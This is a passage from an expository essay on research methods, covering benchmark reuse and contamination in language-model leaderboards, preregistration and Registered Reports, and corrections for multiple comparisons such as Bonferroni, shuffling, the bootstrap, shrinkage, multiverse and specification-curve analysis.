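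But the models stayed in almost the same order. Each point of improvement on the old test sets corresponded to about 1.7 points on the new CIFAR-10 images and 1.1 on the new ImageNet images. Later models lost less accuracy than earlier ones, whereas they should have lost more if reuse had caused the drop, since their developers had more chances to adapt to the old images. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder, and they could recover almost the original ImageNet scores by using only the easiest new images.

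*What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) cites a study of over 100 machine-learning competitions on Kaggle that also found little severe overfitting. The study compared the public rankings, which competitors could see as they worked, with final rankings on separate data. The paper also cites evidence that reusing held-out data does less harm when a model has to choose among many categories, because a score then reveals less about the right answers.

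Fregonara and colleagues tested reuse more directly by training 36,000 models on five data sets. In each run they tried 30 random combinations of settings, such as how fast the model learns, and picked the one that scored best on either the validation data or the test data. Picking on the test data raised the average score by 0.1 to 2.8 percentage points, depending on the type of model. The rankings barely changed when every model had this advantage, but a model that had it alone often overtook others, as 18 of the 40 did.

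They describe the inflation as mild because it was usually smaller than the ordinary variation between runs, but that variation averages out over many runs, while the inflation always goes in the same direction. Stable rankings are enough for someone choosing between models, but a doctor who needs to know how often a test will be right needs an accurate score. Making thirty random tries is also a weaker form of reuse than learning from each result, as a developer might.

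Allouah and Duchi (2026), in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, warn that the reassuring results may not hold for newer benchmarks that report many scores. Blum and Hardt had suggested that reuse does little harm when researchers respond only to clear improvements on the best score so far. Such improvements are rare with a single ranking, but with separate scores for ten tasks, many more submissions can be the best on at least one task. In the worst case, the test set must then grow with the square root of the number of submissions instead of its logarithm. Going from 100 to 10,000 submissions doubles the logarithm but multiplies the square root by ten.

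Allouah and Duchi attacked four language-model benchmarks with up to 32,768 random submissions each. When the leaderboard showed a submission's task scores only if no earlier submission had done at least as well on every task, the attacker falsely took first place in 95 per cent of trials. When it showed only new records for the overall score, the attacker succeeded in 49 per cent. They leave open how often ordinary development, without a deliberate attack, causes the same problem.

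### Selective submission to a leaderboard

Companies can also gain by testing many models on the same benchmark and publishing only the best score. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. It found that Meta had privately tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4, and that the site did not require companies to publish all their scores.

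To measure the advantage, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1,069 and 1,052, and four other models ranked between them. The margins of error were about 20 points each way, so a 17-point gap is unsurprising, but a company that published only the higher score would benefit from chance. With margins of that size, the highest score among 27 identical models would be about 22 points above their true level on average.

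It is hard to say how much private testing inflated any particular score, because companies usually test versions that really differ, and some of the gain from picking the best is then real. Singh and colleagues' simulations do not provide a reliable estimate, since their article reports in one place a gain of about 100 points from ten versions and in another a gain of about 50 points from twenty. Several of the researchers also work at Cohere, whose models compete on the site.

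LMArena replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that all companies may test several versions, and that the selection bias "vanishes rapidly" as new votes come in. New votes do dilute the luck, but only gradually. If a model was chosen after 2,000 votes and then receives 6,000 more, about a quarter of the original luck remains in its score. The site's policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, also requires companies to confirm in writing that the model they tested is the one they intend to release.

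### Test questions in the training data

Language models learn from huge collections of text, which may include the benchmark questions and their answers. A model that has memorised a question should do worse when the wording changes, so Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, compared the scores of 47 public models on original and reworded questions. The models' rankings on the two versions were almost identical, with a correlation of 0.997, and no model moved more than three places. But a model that researchers had deliberately trained on the test questions fell 17 places on a mathematics benchmark.

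The 47 models belong to older generations, such as Llama 2 and 3. Some newer models differ much more from one another in how many test questions they have seen. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) examines four recent models on 20 benchmarks. One of them, ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, reproduced 96 per cent of the problems in a programming benchmark word for word, along with the official solutions, although none of that text was in its prompt. Another, DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base, reproduced 9 per cent.

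Counting every leaked question as wrong lowered ERNIE's average score from 85.2 to 68.6, which moved it from first to last among the four. DeepSeek's fell only from 78.0 to 76.5. This adjustment is harsh, because ERNIE could probably have solved some of the leaked questions without having seen them. Its true rank is therefore uncertain, but its original lead is no longer good evidence that it was the best.

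Leakage also led OpenAI to stop reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, a major benchmark of 500 programming tasks taken from public code. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that all the leading models OpenAI tested could reproduce parts of some tasks or their solutions. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible from the instructions alone, and in one case its reasoning included a detail from the published software that the hidden tests required. OpenAI recommended switching to SWE-bench Pro, where it had found less leakage, but later estimated that about 30 per cent of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro were broken.

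## Does preregistration prevent the problem in practice?

Held-out data protect a result only if a researcher has enough cases to set some aside, and someone running one small experiment usually needs them all. That researcher can instead preregister the study, which means writing down the hypotheses and analysis choices before seeing the data and putting the dated plan on a public register. Medical researchers adopted the practice before psychologists did. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) reports that the American register ClinicalTrials.gov opened in 2000 and now has over half a million entries. The Open Science Framework, which many psychologists use, has more than 100,000.

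### What a plan has to fix

Preregistration replaces a test whose choices depend on the data, which Gelman and Loken write as T(y; φ(y)), with one whose choices are fixed in advance, T(y; φ). The analyst in the herbal drink example could register a plan to test only the men and still mention any difference she later noticed among the women.

Preregistration works only for the choices the plan covers. Suppose the training-course modeller wants to use a new intake to test her idea that poorly motivated people are more likely to quit. The table shows two plans she could register.

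| Choice | Vague plan | Exact plan |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | "Dropping out" | Off the college register six months after the start; people who switched course have not quit |
| Predictor | "Motivation" | The sum of eight named items, each scored 0 to 3 |
| Cutoff | Nothing | A score of 10 or more predicts quitting |
| Exclusions | "Unusable answers" | Anyone who left more than two of the eight items blank |
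| Coding of other blanks | Nothing | The average of the person's other answers |
| Controls | "Relevant background variables" | None |
| Test | "Appropriate statistics" | One chi-squared test at the 5 per cent level, reported with sensitivity and specificity |
| Surprises | Nothing | If fewer than 15 people quit, add the next intake before running the test |

Both plans contain the same prediction, but the vague one would hardly restrict her. If she could defend two definitions of quitting, two exclusion rules, two sets of controls, three sets of items and five cutoffs, 120 analyses would comply with it. She could search through them and still truthfully write that she had preregistered the study.

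The last row is a rule for a foreseeable problem. It lets her sample size depend on the data, but this is harmless because she can't tell from the number of quitters whether they had high scores. Other rules can do harm even when written down in advance. If the herbal-drink analyst had registered a plan to test whichever sex showed the stronger difference, her false positive rate would still be 9.75 per cent. But anyone who read the plan could calculate that rate and correct for it by requiring a p-value below about 0.025 instead of 0.05.

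A plan can also contain too many tests, and describing each one precisely does not make it less likely that one of them will be significant by chance.

### Registered Reports

Ordinary preregistration leaves researchers with a strong motive to find something significant, because journals still choose what to publish after seeing the results. A Registered Report changes the order:

1. The researchers send a journal their question, methods and analysis plan before they collect the data.
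2. Reviewers criticise the plan, and the researchers revise it.
3. If the editors are satisfied, they promise to publish the article whatever the results, provided the researchers follow the plan.
4. The researchers carry out the study and add the results, with any unplanned analyses in a separate section.
5. Reviewers check that the researchers kept to the plan and that their conclusions follow from the results.

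The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, reports that in 2013 *Cortex* became the first journal to accept Registered Reports. The format addresses publication bias as well as forking paths, since editors cannot reject a study for finding no effect. Unlike reviewers of an ordinary article, reviewers of a Registered Report see the study plan before the data are collected, so they can ask the researchers to add a missing exclusion rule.

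### How closely researchers follow their plans

The Institute for Replication, which organises checks of published research, had 67 independent teams try to reproduce 64 articles from the journal *Psychological Science*. The articles were from 2024 and 2025 and made up about 44 per cent of those eligible. *What We Learned from Trying to Reproduce Psychological Science* (Brodeur, Abdul Baki and Fazio, 2026) reports the results. Fifty of the 67 reports concerned an article with at least one preregistered study, and the teams recorded what the preregistered plans specified.

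| Detail | Share of plans that specified it |
|---|---|
| Hypotheses, main outcome, main predictor, statistical model, sample size, inclusion or exclusion rules | Over 90% for each |
| Control variables | A little over half |
| Data cleaning | Fewer than half |
| Robustness checks, subgroup analyses | A minority |
| Correction for multiple tests | Under 10% |

Most plans therefore covered the choices in the top row, but many left open other choices that can inflate a result just as much. In simulations by Simmons and colleagues, being free to decide how to use a single control variable more than doubled the false positive rate.

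Data cleaning is also the hardest part for an outsider to check. The raw data were fully available for only 46 per cent of the articles. Teams could fully reproduce 58 per cent of the articles from the final data set, but only 28 per cent from the raw data.

The team found at least one deviation from the plan in 42 of the 50 reports on preregistered work. Seventeen of those 42 disclosed none of their deviations. The most common deviations concerned the design or which results the researchers reported, followed by changes to the statistical model.

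A deviation can be as minor as recruiting 203 people instead of 200, so it is not necessarily p-hacking, and these counts do not show how many of the changes affected a conclusion. But readers who see that a study was preregistered are likely to assume that its p-values come from planned tests. If researchers depart from the plan without mentioning it, readers can discover this only by comparing the article with the plan. They cannot make that comparison for an article with no plan.

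### Do preregistered studies report fewer successes?

If preregistration prevents false positives, preregistered studies should support their hypotheses less often. *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared the first hypothesis in each of 71 Registered Reports in psychology with the first hypothesis in each of 152 randomly sampled ordinary articles. The results were positive in 96 per cent of the ordinary articles and 44 per cent of the Registered Reports.

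The 96 per cent figure would be suspicious even without the comparison. A study's power is its chance of getting a significant result when the effect is real. If every hypothesis in psychology were true and every study had a power of 80 per cent, only 80 per cent of studies would succeed. If about half the hypotheses were true, with the same power and no selection, about 44 per cent would succeed.

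Even so, the format may not have caused the whole difference, because researchers may prefer Registered Reports for risky ideas or for retesting findings they doubt. O'Mahony (2023), in *Comparative Analysis of Registered Reports and the Standard Research Literature*, tried to make the comparison fairer by matching each of 170 Registered Reports with two similar ordinary articles. The Registered Reports again supported their hypotheses less often. Matching can make the topics and methods more alike, but it cannot account for how confident the researchers were in their ideas.

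Wiseman and Watt (2026), in *Study preregistration*, describe an early version of Registered Reports that parapsychologists used long before mainstream psychologists did. These reports contained fewer significant results than traditional articles in the field. If there are no psychic effects, all of those significant results are false positives, and the difference can't be explained by traditional articles testing more true hypotheses.

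The evidence on preregistration without advance acceptance by a journal is mixed. Schäfer and Schwarz (2019), in *The Meaningfulness of Effect Sizes in Psychological Research*, found a median correlation of 0.16 in preregistered studies, significantly smaller than in other studies. *Brain Association Studies in 2024* examined 515 studies that related brain measures to psychological ones. Of the 26 preregistered studies, 81 per cent reported at least one significant association, compared with 97 per cent of the rest. The lower rate reflects only five preregistered studies without a significant result.

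Van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues (2023), in *Preregistration in practice*, compared 193 preregistered psychology studies with 193 related ones that were not preregistered. They had predicted fewer positive results and smaller effects in the preregistered studies, but found neither. Vaccaro mistakenly cites this study as evidence that preregistration reduces both.

### Registration with and without an analysis plan

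The results may be mixed because many registrations restrict very little. Brodeur, Cook and colleagues (2024) could test this in *Do Pre-registration and Pre-analysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?* because economists often register a trial without attaching an analysis plan. They collected 15,992 test statistics from 314 articles on randomised trials in 15 leading economics journals and estimated how much more likely a significant result was to be published than a non-significant one.

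| Trials | Articles | Advantage of a significant result |
|---|---|---|
| Not preregistered | 231 | 1.67 times |
| Preregistered | 83 | 1.65 times |
| – with an analysis plan | 44 | 1.38 times |
| – without an analysis plan | 39 | 2.09 times |

Registration made almost no difference on its own. Among registered trials, those with a plan did much better than those without.

A second method gave a similar result. If nobody selects results, about as many should fall just above the threshold for significance as just below it. Among registered trials, these borderline results were about 10 percentage points less likely to be significant when there was a plan. But at the more lenient 10 per cent significance level, a plan made no difference.

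When Brodeur, Cook and colleagues added the unregistered trials to this second comparison, the trials with plans did not do significantly better than the unregistered ones. This weakens the case that detailed plans work and bare registrations do not. Perhaps the trials registered without a plan were unusually selective, and the plans themselves did little. Economists who choose to write a plan may also be more careful in other ways. For the same reason, the researchers warn that the benefit might disappear if journals made plans compulsory, since reluctant economists could write poor ones.

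They also compared the registrations with the articles. Some registrations gave only a vague outcome, such as "health outcomes", rather than a specific one, such as the incidence of cardiac arrest. About a third of the estimates in the registered articles used outcomes that the registration did not mention, and eight articles contained no registered outcomes. They found no clear evidence that articles with specific registrations had less p-hacking than those with vague ones. They counted any trial registered before it ended as preregistered, but only 29 articles described trials registered before they started.

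None of these studies randomly assigned researchers to preregister, so they all compare people who chose to preregister with people who did not. The success rate is also an imperfect measure, because it falls when researchers report fewer false positives but also when they test worse ideas or run studies too small to detect real effects.

### A retracted success story

A 2023 article in *Nature Human Behaviour* seemed to offer more direct evidence. John Protzko and colleagues reported that 86 per cent of their replications of newly discovered effects had succeeded, and credited practices such as preregistration, large samples and openness about methods. The team included some of the best-known advocates of these practices.

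Joseph Bak-Coleman and Berna Devezer objected that the project could not support this claim. In an early version of their critique, quoted in *More on possibly rigor-enhancing practices in quantitative psychology research* (2023), they pointed out that the study was observational. To show that the practices raised the replication rate, the project would have needed similar studies that did not use those practices.

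Their published critique, *Claims about scientific rigour require rigour*, adds that the project had not set out to study replicability. Its original question was whether merely investigating an effect changes it. The analyses of replicability were also not preregistered, although the article claimed they were.

The journal retracted the article in September 2024, after investigating for more than seven months. Its reasons included the missing preregistration and the "selection of outcome measures and analyses with knowledge of the data". Jessica Hullman, who reviewed the case for the journal, writes in *Well, today we find our heroes flying along smoothly…* (2024) that the article claimed the pilot studies were preregistered too, but she could find plans for only a handful.

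The retraction means that this article is not evidence that preregistration works, but it does not show that preregistration fails. The project's public files helped expose the problem, but only because critics compared the article with what the team had planned. According to Hullman, two reviewers had complained before publication about the missing details of the pilot studies, and the journal published the article anyway.

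### Plans for data that already exist

The date on a plan proves when the researcher registered it, but not whether they had already seen the data. This matters most for people who work with existing data, such as election results, share prices or public surveys. The journal Replication Research's instructions to authors, *Submissions*, allow researchers to preregister analyses of existing data, but require them to disclose whether they already had access to the data when they registered.

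Access to a dataset is only a rough guide to what a researcher knows about it. Some researchers never open a file they have, and others already know the outcomes without having the file. Anyone who registers a rule for "predicting" American elections from 1980 to 2024 already knows who won them. A financial economist with a new predictor has probably read about dozens of others that worked on the same share prices.

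Brodeur, Cook and colleagues faced this problem in their own study of preregistration. They wrote their plan after collecting the test statistics but before recording which trials were preregistered. They say they had run no analyses by then, but they cannot prove it, so they ask readers to treat the study as exploratory. They also had not planned to compare trials with and without analysis plans.

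The safest solution is to register a prediction about outcomes that have not happened yet, such as the next election or the next five years of share prices. When waiting is impractical, a colleague can hide or shuffle the outcomes while the analyst settles the exclusions and coding, a method called blind analysis. The training-course modeller could have dropped her badly worded questions without knowing who quit, so that the outcomes could not influence her choice. Blind analysis seems to be rare, at least in brain research, where none of the 515 studies in *Brain Association Studies in 2024* reported using it.

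### Experiments on AI agents

Miao and colleagues studied AI agents that analysed data. In other experiments, the agents are participants, as when researchers give a language model an economic game or a moral dilemma and record what it does. Vaccaro argues that these experiments need preregistration even more than experiments on people do, because they leave researchers more choices and cost very little to repeat.

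A researcher can change the model, its version, the prompt's wording, or the temperature, which controls how random the answers are. When a model refuses to answer, they can ask again or leave the refusal out. If the answers are free text, the researcher also needs a way to score them, which is often another language model with its own prompt. Each new attempt takes seconds and costs pennies, and readers won't learn about it unless the researcher reports it.

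To show how much these choices matter, Vaccaro tested language models for anchoring, in which a number someone has just seen pulls their next estimate towards it. The experiment had 2,430 versions, combining nine models, three system prompts, three distances between the anchor and the answer, three ways of presenting the anchor, five questions and two rules for outliers. On the anchoring index, 0 means no anchoring, and people typically score between 0.3 and 0.6. The models' scores ranged from below 0, where the anchor pushed estimates away, to above 1.

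A researcher could therefore report that language models are anchored like people, that they are immune, or that they do the opposite. They could also pick three models from different companies that happened to agree and present the agreement as evidence that the result was robust. The range of results somewhat exaggerates the effect of arbitrary choices, because anchoring may really be stronger for some questions than others. But a researcher who reported only a few of the versions could still mislead readers.

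Vaccaro proposes a registration form that requires the following:

- the exact model version and the date of access, since companies sometimes change a model without changing its name
- the full text of every prompt
- the temperature and other settings, including limits on length and retries
- the treatment of refusals and garbled answers
- the scoring rule, with the version and prompt of any model that does the scoring
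- the number of prompts and models the researcher tried beforehand, and whether those trials shaped the hypothesis

The form also allows if–then rules, such as switching to harder questions if the models get more than 90 per cent right in a pilot. Anyone who plans to test several models or prompts has to list them all in advance and report every result.

John Horton and colleagues have questioned whether preregistration is worthwhile when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. Vaccaro replies that the low cost makes it easy to search for a result. This seems right, but it also makes it easy to run the experiment first and register it afterwards. Researchers are asked to confirm on the form that they have not started collecting data, but a dishonest researcher could lie.

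The low cost helps sceptics too. Anyone could test the registered plan on new questions or a newly released model, whereas rerunning the published code would only repeat the path the researcher chose. Vaccaro doubts that busy reviewers would run such tests often, and therefore wants the original researchers, who know what they tried, to be responsible for them.

### Rigidity, cost and surprises

Some philosophers deny that the timing of a hypothesis matters to the evidence, but preregistration also faces practical objections. The most common is that studies rarely go as planned. Brodeur, Cook and colleagues cite trials in which many participants drop out or few take up the treatment. A better statistical method may also appear while a long trial is running. Researchers who kept strictly to their plans would then have to report analyses they knew to be poor.

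Researchers can change a preregistered plan as long as they disclose the change. Replication Research asks authors to describe each deviation, justify it and explain how it might affect the results. Suppose the college misprints one of the modeller's eight questions, so she has to drop it and lower the cutoff. If she does this before learning who quit, her test is as good as the original one. If she notices the misprint only after the rule has failed, the change depends on the data again, and disclosing it does not make the p-value valid. Readers then need to see the result with and without the question.

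Preregistration also takes time. The economics articles contained an average of 51 test statistics each, and a thorough plan has to cover all of them. Brodeur, Cook and colleagues suggest that writing one is hardest for junior researchers and those without assistants, and they do not judge whether the benefits justify the effort. They found relatively little p-hacking in these trials to begin with, so they think plans might help more in other kinds of economic research.

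Commenting on the retraction, Gelman wrote that preregistration can improve good science but cannot make bad science good. An exact plan would have protected the modeller from overfitting, but her estimate of sensitivity would still have been very uncertain because she had only 20 quitters.

Preregistration allows exploration as long as researchers label it, though some researchers fear that plans will discourage unexpected discoveries. A surprising result can become the hypothesis of the next registered study, as when Tracy and Beall tested their idea about the weather on new participants. Brodeur, Cook and colleagues mention a proposal by the economist Abhijit Banerjee and others for researchers who find their plan too confining. These researchers would publish a short report with the results of every planned analysis and write a separate article that could depart from the plan.

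## Can a result be corrected after the choices have been made?

Preregistration and held-out data help only researchers who arrange them in advance, and most published results have neither. How far a critic can correct such a result depends on what is known about the search for variables and cutoffs that produced it. If the researchers recorded every analysis, or a computer can repeat the search, a critic can calculate how good a result the same search would have produced by chance alone. Otherwise, a critic can still show how much the result changes when the variables and cutoffs change.

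### Twenty tests on record

Suppose a college uses 20 measures to compare trainees who quit with trainees who stayed, and keeps all 20 p-values. If none of the measures is related to quitting and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 per cent.

The Bonferroni correction divides the significance threshold by the number of tests, which here gives 0.05/20, or 0.0025. This keeps the chance of any false positive among the 20 tests to at most 5 per cent. The correction is strict, so it misses many real effects.

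Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg proposed a more lenient rule in 1995. It limits the false discovery rate, which is the average share of false positives among the results declared significant:

1. Rank the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Give each one its own threshold, 0.05 × rank / number of tests.
3. Find the last p-value in the ranking that is at or below its threshold.
4. Declare that result significant, along with every result ranked above it.

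In this invented example, seven of the 20 p-values are below 0.05:

| Rank | p-value | Bonferroni threshold | False discovery threshold | Significant after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0004 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 | Under both |
| 2 | 0.0019 | 0.0025 | 0.0050 | Under both |
| 3 | 0.0080 | 0.0025 | 0.0075 | False discovery rate only |
| 4 | 0.0095 | 0.0025 | 0.0100 | False discovery rate only |
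| 5 | 0.021 | 0.0025 | 0.0125 | Neither |
| 6 | 0.034 | 0.0025 | 0.0150 | Neither |
| 7 | 0.047 | 0.0025 | 0.0175 | Neither |

The third result misses its own threshold but still counts, because the fourth meets its threshold.

Both methods require an accurate count of the tests, including comparisons made only by eye. A commenter on Gelman's blog gives the example of a drug trial with three doses, where researchers notice that women on the high dose did much better than men on the low dose. They run one test, but three doses and two sexes make six groups, so there were 15 pairs they could have noticed.

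Critics can sometimes estimate the number of possible comparisons themselves. Gelman, Hill and Yajima (2009), in *Why we (usually) don't have to worry about multiple comparisons*, discuss a study that reported that 52 per cent of the babies of very attractive people were girls, compared with 44 per cent for everyone else (p = 0.015). Attractiveness had five levels and the survey had several waves, so they counted 20 plausible comparisons. The p-value is well above the resulting Bonferroni threshold of 0.0025.

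Bonferroni is too strict when the tests overlap, as tests of neighbouring cutoffs do, which is why cutoffs have their own formula.

### Shuffling the outcomes

The training-course modeller did not run a list of separate tests, because each of her choices depended on the last. If she can write those choices as a program, she can find out how well the same search does when there is nothing to find:

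1. Write the whole procedure as a program, with rules for dropping items, setting the cutoff and excluding people.
2. Run it on the real data and note the accuracy.
3. Deal out the 20 "quit" and 40 "stayed" labels at random among the 60 people, leaving their answers alone.
4. Run the whole program again. It may drop different items and choose a different cutoff. Note the accuracy.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until there are 999 shuffled results.
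6. Count the shuffled results that are at least as accurate as the real one, add one, and divide by 1,000. This is the corrected p-value.

If 180 of the 999 shuffled data sets reached her accuracy of 76 per cent, the corrected p-value would be 0.18, not 0.0002. She does not need to know how many analyses the search involves or how much they overlap.

The method assumes that, if there were no effect, every arrangement of the labels would be equally likely. This assumption can fail when cases come in groups. Miao and colleagues therefore shuffled the immigration figures by country and year. Shuffling them among individual respondents would have treated the data as far more informative than they are.

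### Estimating optimism with the bootstrap

A corrected p-value does not tell the modeller how accurate her rule will be on new people. She can estimate that with the bootstrap, which treats her 60 trainees as if they were the whole population and draws new samples from them:

1. Run the whole procedure on the original data and note the accuracy.
2. Draw 60 people at random from the original 60, putting each one back before the next draw, so that some appear several times and others not at all.
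3. Run the whole procedure on this sample, choices included, and note how accurate the new rule is on it.
4. Apply the same rule to the original 60 people and note its accuracy there.
5. Subtract the second accuracy from the first. The difference is one estimate of the optimism.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 a few hundred times, average the differences, and subtract the average from the accuracy in step 1.

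Suppose the rules are right, on average, for 81 per cent of the people in their own samples and 68 per cent of the original 60 people. The estimated optimism is 13 points, and the corrected accuracy is 76 − 13, or 63 per cent. Accuracy in her second intake was 60 per cent.

The estimate tends to be too low when a procedure overfits badly. A sample of 60 drawn in this way contains about 38 different people, so step 4 tests each rule partly on people whose data were used to build it. A refinement called the .632+ bootstrap gives more weight to the people left out of each sample.

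Shuffling and the bootstrap, like cross-validation, cannot repeat choices that the modeller made by eye, so the corrected figures will still be too favourable if she made any.

### Selective inference

Selective inference corrects a p-value by comparing the result only with other data sets that would have led to the same selection. Suppose a researcher reports a predictor only if its p-value is below 0.05, and reports one with a p-value of 0.03. If the predictor is useless, its p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so three fifths of the values below 0.05 are also below 0.03. The corrected p-value is therefore 0.6. The original p-value would have to be 0.0025 or less for the corrected one to be 0.05 or less. For methods such as the lasso and stepwise selection, statisticians have worked out which data sets would have led to the same choice of variables, but the resulting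 confidence intervals are often very wide. The calculation also requires an exact rule for which choices the researcher would have made with different data, which Gelman and Loken write as φ(y). A researcher who chose by eye cannot write down such a rule.

### Shrinkage

Gelman, Hill and Yajima argue that researchers who compare many groups can often do without such corrections. Bonferroni leaves each estimate where it is and widens the interval around it. A multilevel model moves the estimates themselves. It treats the true effects in the different groups as draws from one distribution and pulls each estimate towards the overall average, which statisticians call shrinkage or partial pooling. In the simplest case:

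shrunken estimate = overall average + w × (raw estimate − overall average), where w = τ² / (τ² + s²)

Here τ is the standard deviation of the true effects across groups, and s is the standard error of the raw estimate. An estimate moves further when it is noisier or when the groups are more alike.

Their example comes from experiments in eight schools on coaching for a college entrance test. The average effect was about 8 points, and 5 is a plausible value for τ. The table shows three of the schools.

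| School | Raw effect | Standard error | w | Shrunken effect, by the formula | Shrunken effect, full model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 28 | 15 | 0.10 | 10 | 11 |
| G | 18 | 10 | 0.20 | 10 | 10 |
| E | −1 | 9 | 0.24 | 6 | 5 |

The last column differs slightly because the full model estimates the average and τ from the data. Coaching at school A looked far better than at school E before shrinkage, but most of the difference was probably noise.

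Gelman and colleagues then simulated 1,000 such studies with τ set at 5 and compared every pair of schools, making 28 comparisons per study. Without shrinkage, 47 per cent of the studies had at least one significant difference, and only 63 per cent of the significant differences were in the right direction. Shrinkage lowered the first figure to 5 per cent and raised the second to 89 per cent, without any adjustment for the number of comparisons.

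Shrinkage can also preserve findings that a correction would discard. Gelman and colleagues analysed a programme for premature and underweight babies at eight sites. The effect was significant at seven sites without correction, at six when they controlled the false discovery rate and at five with Bonferroni. When they divided the babies further by birth weight, four of the Bonferroni intervals included zero, while none of the intervals from the multilevel model came close to zero. The effects were mostly positive, so the model pulled the weaker estimates up towards a positive average.

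They also object to the aim of the usual corrections, which is to avoid declaring an effect when the true effect is exactly zero. They argue that hardly any effect in social science is exactly zero, and that the errors that matter are getting the direction wrong or badly misjudging the size. For example, American states certainly differ in their average maths scores, and comparing them with the multilevel model revealed more clear differences than using a false discovery correction did.

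### Why Gelman came to worry more

Gelman's *In one of life's horrible ironies* mentions this article alongside the one on forking paths and notes that he now spends a lot of time worrying about multiple comparisons. The post gives no reason, but the two articles are compatible. The first says that researchers need not worry if they put all the comparisons into one multilevel model. The second is about researchers who choose one comparison based on the data and report it with an ordinary p-value. A reply under a 2008 post by Gelman about the first article had already pointed out that anyone who is not doing partial pooling does have to worry.

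Gelman and Loken also acknowledge that the practical difficulties of multilevel modelling "are not trivial". With few comparisons, or comparisons that differ in kind, the answer can depend heavily on the model's assumptions. Eight schools that tried the same sort of coaching are easy to treat as draws from one distribution, but it is much harder to choose a distribution that covers shirt colours, fertile days and exclusion rules.

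In *No tradeoff between regularization and discovery* (2017), Gelman still recommends the approach for a study that tried large numbers of drug combinations on many untreatable illnesses, and expects that none of the claims would look as strong after shrinkage. He would rather researchers present all the relevant comparisons, ideally in a multilevel model, than pick the most extreme one and correct its p-value.

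### Multiverse analysis

In a multiverse analysis, the analyst lists the defensible options at each choice point, runs every combination, and reports all the results. This can be done even when nobody knows which comparisons the original researchers tried. Steegen, Tuerlinckx and colleagues did this in *Increasing Transparency Through a Multiverse Analysis* (2016), using data from Durante and colleagues' studies of fertility, religion and politics.

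Steegen and colleagues took most of the alternatives from other articles by Durante and her collaborators. They used five definitions of the fertile and infertile days, two ways of estimating when a woman's next period would start, three ways of dividing women into single and committed, three rules about irregular cycles, and two rules about women who were unsure of their dates. Of the 180 possible combinations for the first study, they removed 60 that contradicted themselves and ran the other 120. The second study had a third way of estimating the next period, so they ran 210 combinations for it.

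Durante and colleagues had reported that fertility affected single and committed women differently. The table shows how often that interaction was significant.

| Outcome | Original p-value | Significant in the multiverse |
|---|---|---|
| Religiosity, first study | 0.012 | 7 of 120 (6%) |
| Religiosity, second study | 0.004 | 88 of 210 (42%) |
| Economic attitudes | Not significant | 8% |
| Social attitudes | 0.001 | 49% |
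| Voting preference | 0.004 | 46% |
| Donation preference | 0.002 | 57% |

Steegen and colleagues conclude that the first result is too fragile to take seriously. The others depend on which options a reader finds most convincing. For social attitudes, the result depended almost entirely on how the analysis classified women who said they were "dating or involved with only one partner". The interaction was significant in most analyses that counted them as single, as the original did, and in none that counted them as committed. A clearer question would have removed this ambiguity and cut the multiverse by two thirds. This finding is more useful than the percentages because the next researcher can act on it.

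Preregistration would not have revealed the ambiguity, because readers would still have seen the result for only one definition.

### Reading a grid of 60 results

Suppose a college with 300 trainees wants to know whether those with high questionnaire scores, which indicate low motivation, do worse. It can choose from three outcomes, four exclusion rules and five sets of control variables, which makes 60 possible analyses (3 × 4 × 5). Each cell of this invented table covers five analyses, one for each set of controls. It shows the range of the estimated difference between high and low scorers in percentage points, with the number of significant results in brackets.

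| Outcome | Nobody excluded | Excluding people who skipped questions | Excluding people who answered too fast | Excluding both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quit within six months | 4 to 7 (0) | 13 to 17 (5) | 5 to 8 (0) | 14 to 18 (5) |
| Quit at any time | 2 to 5 (0) | 8 to 12 (1) | 3 to 6 (0) | 9 to 13 (2) |
| Failed the final exam | −3 to 1 (0) | −1 to 3 (0) | −2 to 1 (0) | 0 to 3 (0) |

Thirteen of the 60 results are significant, and all 13 depend on excluding people who skipped questions. Excluding people who answered too fast makes little difference, and neither do the controls, since the five results in each cell are close together. The college should find out who skipped questions, because if many of them scored high and stayed on the course, leaving them out creates much of the effect.

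The grid also shows how a robustness check can mislead. A researcher could exclude the people who skipped questions, report the effect on quitting within six months, and truthfully add that the result holds with five different sets of controls. But this check varies only the choice of controls, which makes no difference to the result.

The 60 results come from the same 300 people, so they are not 60 separate pieces of evidence. If motivation had nothing to do with the outcomes, on average three of the 60 would be significant. But most data sets would give none, and a few would give a dozen or more, so a count of 13 is hard to judge without a further test.

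### The specification curve

Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson provide such a test. They describe three steps in *Specification Curve* (2015):

1. List all the reasonable specifications (their word for analysis paths), leaving out any that are invalid or that merely duplicate another.
2. Run them all and plot the estimates from lowest to highest, with marks under each one to show which choices produced it.
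3. Shuffle the data many times, run every specification on each shuffled data set, and see how often the whole set of results looks as strong as the real one.

For the college, step 3 means repeatedly shuffling the questionnaire scores among the trainees and running all 60 analyses after each shuffle. If 90 of 1,000 shuffled data sets gave 13 or more significant results, the joint p-value would be about 0.09.

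Simonsohn and colleagues applied the method to a study reporting that hurricanes with feminine names kill more people, supposedly because people take them less seriously. They found 1,728 reasonable specifications. The estimated effect of a feminine name ranged from one fewer death to 12 more, and most estimates were positive, but only 37 were significant. The journal had published four letters from critics, each with an analysis in which the effect disappeared, and Simonsohn and colleagues point out that nearly 1,700 such analyses were possible.

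The published version, *Specification curve analysis* (2020), applies the method to three findings from two articles, the hurricane article and another on discrimination against people with distinctively Black names. One finding was robust, one was weak and one was not robust at all.

### Which paths belong in the grid?

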